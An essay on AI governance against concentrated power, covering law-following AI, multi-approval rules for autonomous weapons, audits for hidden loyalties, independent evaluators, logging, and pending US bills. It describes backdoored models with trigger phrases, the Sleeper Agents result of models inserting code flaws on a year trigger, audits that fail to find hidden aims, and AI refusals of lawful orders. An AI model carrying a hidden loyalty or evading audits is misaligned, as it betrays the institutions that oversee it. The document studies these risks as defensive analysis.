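Mistaken refusals are a serious drawback of having AI systems refuse illegal orders. Suppose a ministry's AI systems receive a million orders a year, ten of them illegal. If the systems refuse 99 percent of the illegal orders and 0.1 percent of the lawful ones, they will refuse about 1,010 orders, only about ten of them illegal. Officials would soon ask for a way to override refusals, and whoever controlled the override could use it to force through the illegal orders.

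Law-following AI would also do little to stop a leader who can change the law. Viktor Orbán's party had enough seats to rewrite Hungary's constitution, so law-following AI would have helped him with much of what he did.

An AI system's refusal stops a ruler only if he cannot retrain or replace the system. Rules for weapons could make that harder. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to approve its use, and restricting weapons to set areas so that nobody can use them against domestic opponents. If five officials each had a 10 percent chance of approving an illegal order, a president who needed three of them would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But this assumes they decide independently, and a president who had appointed all five could expect much better odds. Shared control could also delay the response to a real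 attack.

The United States has few such rules. Only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI models, although these models could eventually run large cyberattacks or command battalions.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Rules of this kind would be useless if a developer had secretly trained the system to serve someone else. A hidden loyalty might stay inactive until the system received a particular phrase. If that phrase were eight words drawn from a vocabulary of 2,000, there would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ possibilities. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about eight billion years.

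Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such behaviour can survive standard safety training methods. They first trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

Auditors are better at finding a model's hidden aims if they can see how developers built it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. These results may be too optimistic, because a real plotter would probably hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers setting a test. Still, they suggest that a government cannot check a model's loyalty just by using it.

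An audit also can't stop anyone by itself. If the company's chief executive decides whether to release the model, the executive can release it even after auditors report a suspicious pattern, and may be the person behind the model's loyalty.

### Rival suppliers and shared access

Governments could protect themselves against a disloyal developer by buying military AI from several companies. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of having built a secret loyalty into its AI. An army that relies on one supplier has a 5 percent chance of being completely compromised. If it divides its units equally among the three, that chance falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the army is compromised rises to 14 percent. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal units would stop the others, which human units have often failed to do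 during coups.

Having several AI suppliers can also weaken a check on the government, because the government can look for the one that sets the fewest limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which said the agreement had similar limits. Forethought thinks the dispute at least made Congress pay attention to these uses.

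Congress and the courts could also be rival centres of power if they had good AI of their own. An executive order gives parts of the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A 30-day lead matters little while progress is slow, but if the amount of work AI can do doubled every month, agencies with early access could do twice as much as everyone else. Forethought recommends training lawmakers and judges to use AI, building tools for them and bringing technical experts into Congress. Their access to AI would only be a real check if the president could not cancel it, because otherwise Congress might lose its AI in the middle of a dispute with him.

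Forethought also wants someone to design a government-led AI project before a crisis makes one seem urgent. The plan could include a board with members from several institutions, outside audits, an expiry date, and guarantees that no single company controls all the technology. These features would matter most after the project succeeded, when its leaders would have the strongest reason to drop them.

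In the United States, state governments can also check presidential power because their officials do not owe their jobs to the president. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI in 2025, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Federal law can remove this check. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called one federal bill the best safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. If state laws stayed in force, companies would have to follow different rules in different states. States also cannot control how the army or the intelligence agencies use AI.

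### Evaluators inside AI companies

Plots against a government usually need secrecy, which is hard to keep when thousands of employees have to help. If AI reduces the number of people involved, fewer employees could reveal the plot, but outsiders with access to the company could partly make up for this.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential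 information and request delays.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only report what it finds. METR still gives the public a new check, since a company that cannot veto a report will find it harder to hide a serious problem. The report could lead employees to protest, customers to leave or Congress to act, but if none of them did, the company could continue as before.

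These arrangements are also voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Schiff (2026) likewise calls for a law requiring every company to accept independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a presidential task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

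### Limits on how governments use AI

No comparable outsiders monitor how governments use AI in war, intelligence or surveillance. Companies often cannot monitor this use because government contracts tend to forbid them from keeping any data. Much of the work is secret, and legislators often lack both access to it and expert staff.

Forethought proposes that agencies log everything their AI systems do and keep the logs as official records. Software could detect suspicious activity and report it to a court or a congressional committee. Congress could also protect whistleblowers who bring it secret information. It could give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, more staff to examine AI in national security. Data brokers can now sell agencies personal data that the agencies might otherwise need a warrant to collect, and Congress could end these sales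 before AI makes such data much more useful.

AI could be easier to audit than human officials, because many systems write out their reasoning and automatically leave records. That advantage may shrink as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps. A complete log would also be valuable to foreign spies. And the logs could restrain someone only if Congress acted on them, for example by refusing to fund a programme.

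According to Forethought, such rules are easier to pass than most because Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year and can add provisions to them. Scandals also create opportunities. In the 1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, exposed abuses by intelligence agencies, and Congress then created a special court to approve some kinds of surveillance.

The main drawback of these checks is slower adoption of AI. A democracy that restricts its own military AI could fall behind a dictatorship that does not, and Forethought accepts that protecting democracy is pointless if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival. It therefore favours safeguards that barely reduce what the systems can do. Logging probably limits them less than requiring several people to approve each use of force.

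### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
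| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What the government could block | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Release of any advanced model that it has not approved | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
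| Who would hold that power | The Secretary of Commerce (July version) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce for releases, and the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, for limits on growth |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would set binding safety standards and hold developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties. It is also the only one that directly addresses AI that builds better AI. It would let CAISI require a minimum level of human oversight, and so effectively ban fully automated AI research. This provision is the most relevant to concentrated power, because automated research could turn a short lead into a decisive one.

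Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that delay would span about 15 years' worth of progress. The bill also includes a faster emergency power, which would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

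The FRONTIER Act's July version put the most detailed limits on the government. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or destroy at least $1 billion of property, in a single incident. An AI model would have to contribute by helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If the danger were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

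These provisions come close to Polybius's idea of a check, because the Secretary can stop a company and a court can stop the Secretary. The bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not avoid the courts by giving the job to another department.

The licensing system in the MONITOR Act would give the government more control than emergency orders, because a company would have to wait for a licence instead of carrying on unless officials act. Unless the law set a deadline, a president could punish a company for criticism by having officials delay its licence. The advantage of licensing is that nobody has to prove a model is dangerous after it is already in use. Hashim and colleagues say the system would largely put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

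A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order models to be shut down in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Moving the power from Commerce to Homeland Security would do little to divide it, because the president can dismiss both secretaries.

The power to block models also depends on having people who can test them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an earlier proposal's requirement for tests before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. An understaffed agency would have to either approve models it had not properly examined or delay every release.

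Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but this may not be enough to pass stricter regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

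In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. He would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself. Amodei opposes a general pause.

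The wait is meant to give human institutions time to respond. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared their slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four steps a year in which one model helps to build a much stronger one, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. A longer wait would give auditors more time to look for a hidden loyalty before one model could pass it on to the next. It would also slow a leading company that was using AI to pull away from its competitors. But developers in countries without the rule could overtake the ones that obeyed it.

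David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry, or its largest companies, shapes regulation for its own benefit. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had already criticized a bill drafted by Anthropic that covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He argued that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley.

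Rules that apply above a fixed threshold of training compute could protect established developers from newcomers. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its historical rate, a training run ten times as large as today's will cost the same in about four to 13 years, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies. Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit that costs $10 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million.

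Lawmakers can design a bill to reduce this risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times higher, and let the regulator raise it. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have had to hire an independent verifier. Such a rule costs the largest developers most, so it is a poor way for them to keep out competitors.

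Axios also reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support does not settle whether Sacks is right. They might have agreed because the danger is real, but established companies would also support a rule that kept newcomers out. By December, Amodei's proposals were getting a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

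Sacks proposes instead that companies restrain themselves. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks answered Amodei in September by telling the leading companies to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Relying on self-restraint avoids giving the government a new power it could abuse. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and self-restraint does not protect against executives who want power for themselves.

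### Should powerful AI be widely available or centrally controlled?

Many of these measures require a choice between spreading AI and centralising it. If many people have powerful AI, a ruler will find it harder to dominate them, but criminals and terrorists will have it too. Central control keeps powerful AI away from most attackers but gives great power to whoever is in charge.

Supporters of wide access can argue that its dangers are easier to recover from than those of concentrated power. After most cyberattacks, people repair the damage and improve their defences, whereas people living under an automated dictatorship might never be able to remove it. Several independent groups with good AI could also find a hidden loyalty or expose a false claim that a single authority would miss. Many would-be attackers already face defenders with far more computing power.

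Opponents of central control also doubt that governments would use it only for safety. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) argues that the bill would mean comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Any body enforcing such a ban would have to know who was using large amounts of computing power and be able to stop them. A future ruler could use the same records and powers against opponents.

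The case for central control is strongest where attack is much easier than defence. Someone who used AI to design a highly infectious virus might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. If each organisation with unrestricted access to such AI had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk would be about 0.5 percent with five organisations and about 63 percent with a thousand. By Hobbes's reasoning, frightened people would accept almost any ruler who promised to protect them after such an attack, so spreading AI too widely could itself lead to rule by one.

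In that example, five organisations might be enough to check one another, and nearly all the danger would come from the next 995. This suggests keeping the most dangerous capabilities with a few independent holders. However, a small group can collude more easily, which is why David Friedman thought thousands of protection agencies would be safer than two or three. The group would also have to be subject to an authority that decided who belonged to it.

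The best choice depends partly on how much power the most advanced AI would give its owner. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a "dominance" view, in which the first country or company to build superintelligence can easily disarm everyone else. If this is right, a balance between rivals will last only until one of them builds it, and it would be better to agree beforehand on how to share control. This is why MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies. Amadori and colleagues add that a country that built superintelligence first might still be unstable at home.

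They also describe a "replacement" view, in which AI does much of people's work but gives nobody a decisive military advantage. Wide access would then be safer, and central control would have fewer benefits to weigh against the risk of abuse. In an "extinction" view, people are likely to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. It would then make sense to limit the number of projects or ban them, because each one would add to the risk of disaster.

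Governments can also set different rules for AI models offered as an online service and models that people can download. A company that runs an online service can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Most businesses need only the online service. A parliament, a court or an opposition party might need its own copy, because an online service offers little protection against whoever can switch it off.

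### Who checks the checkers?

Outside verifiers could become too friendly with the companies they examine. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each have hired a government-licensed verifier. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argued that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better than trying to write perfect rules. But verifiers might compete to be lenient, since the companies would choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate securities that later collapsed.

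The July version partly addressed this by calling for a yearly GAO report on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The GAO is a good choice because it works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the GAO could only recommend changes.

Government testers would have less reason to please the companies than private assessors would. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run system might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But government testers would still answer to the president, and a government that wanted to use a disloyal model could tell them to approve it.

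In Rome as Polybius described it, the consuls, the Senate and the people could each obstruct the others, so none of them had unchecked power. Adding an inspector above each inspector would still leave someone at the top whom nobody inspects. A modern version of the Roman system might let private evaluators publish what they find about AI companies, regulators block models, courts overturn the regulators' orders, and Congress cut the regulators' funding. These checks cause delay and sometimes deadlock, which would be more harmful if AI shortened the time available for each decision.

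### If the government is the threat

The power to block dangerous models cannot stop a government from abusing AI, because the government holds that power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Other measures do not depend on the executive's cooperation, but a determined leader could try to get around each of them.

| Measure | How it could restrain a government | How a government could defeat it |
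| --- | --- | --- |
| Law-following AI in the armed forces | It refuses an illegal order without waiting for a court | Retrain it, replace it or change the law |
| Court review of orders against AI companies | A judge can cancel an order meant to punish a critic | Ignore the judge |
| Logs that go automatically to Congress | Legislators can cut off money or start an impeachment | Use systems that keep no logs |
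| State AI laws | State officials answer to their own voters | Pass a federal law that overrides them |
| Refusal by AI company employees | The government cannot easily replace scarce experts | Wait until AI can do their jobs |
| Private communication tools | Opponents can organise without being identified | Ban the tools |

Court rulings and votes in Congress depend on people or machines to carry them out. If the president's AI systems ignored a judge, the ruling could be enforced only if someone else could stop those systems. In a fully automated state, AI that follows the law is therefore more important than the other measures, and it has to be in place before the army and police depend on systems loyal to one person.

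Forethought expects public scrutiny and private communication to help against a slow loss of checks on power, but not against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. Private communication also has a drawback: it can hide plotters as well as their opponents.

Employees of AI companies may have more influence now than they will later. Forethought suggests that AI researchers form a coalition and pledge not to work on certain uses of AI. The proposal is based on the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had worked on the atomic bomb. It supported the McMahon Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control. Leading AI researchers can make similar demands because companies pay so much to keep them, but they will lose that power if AI takes over their research.
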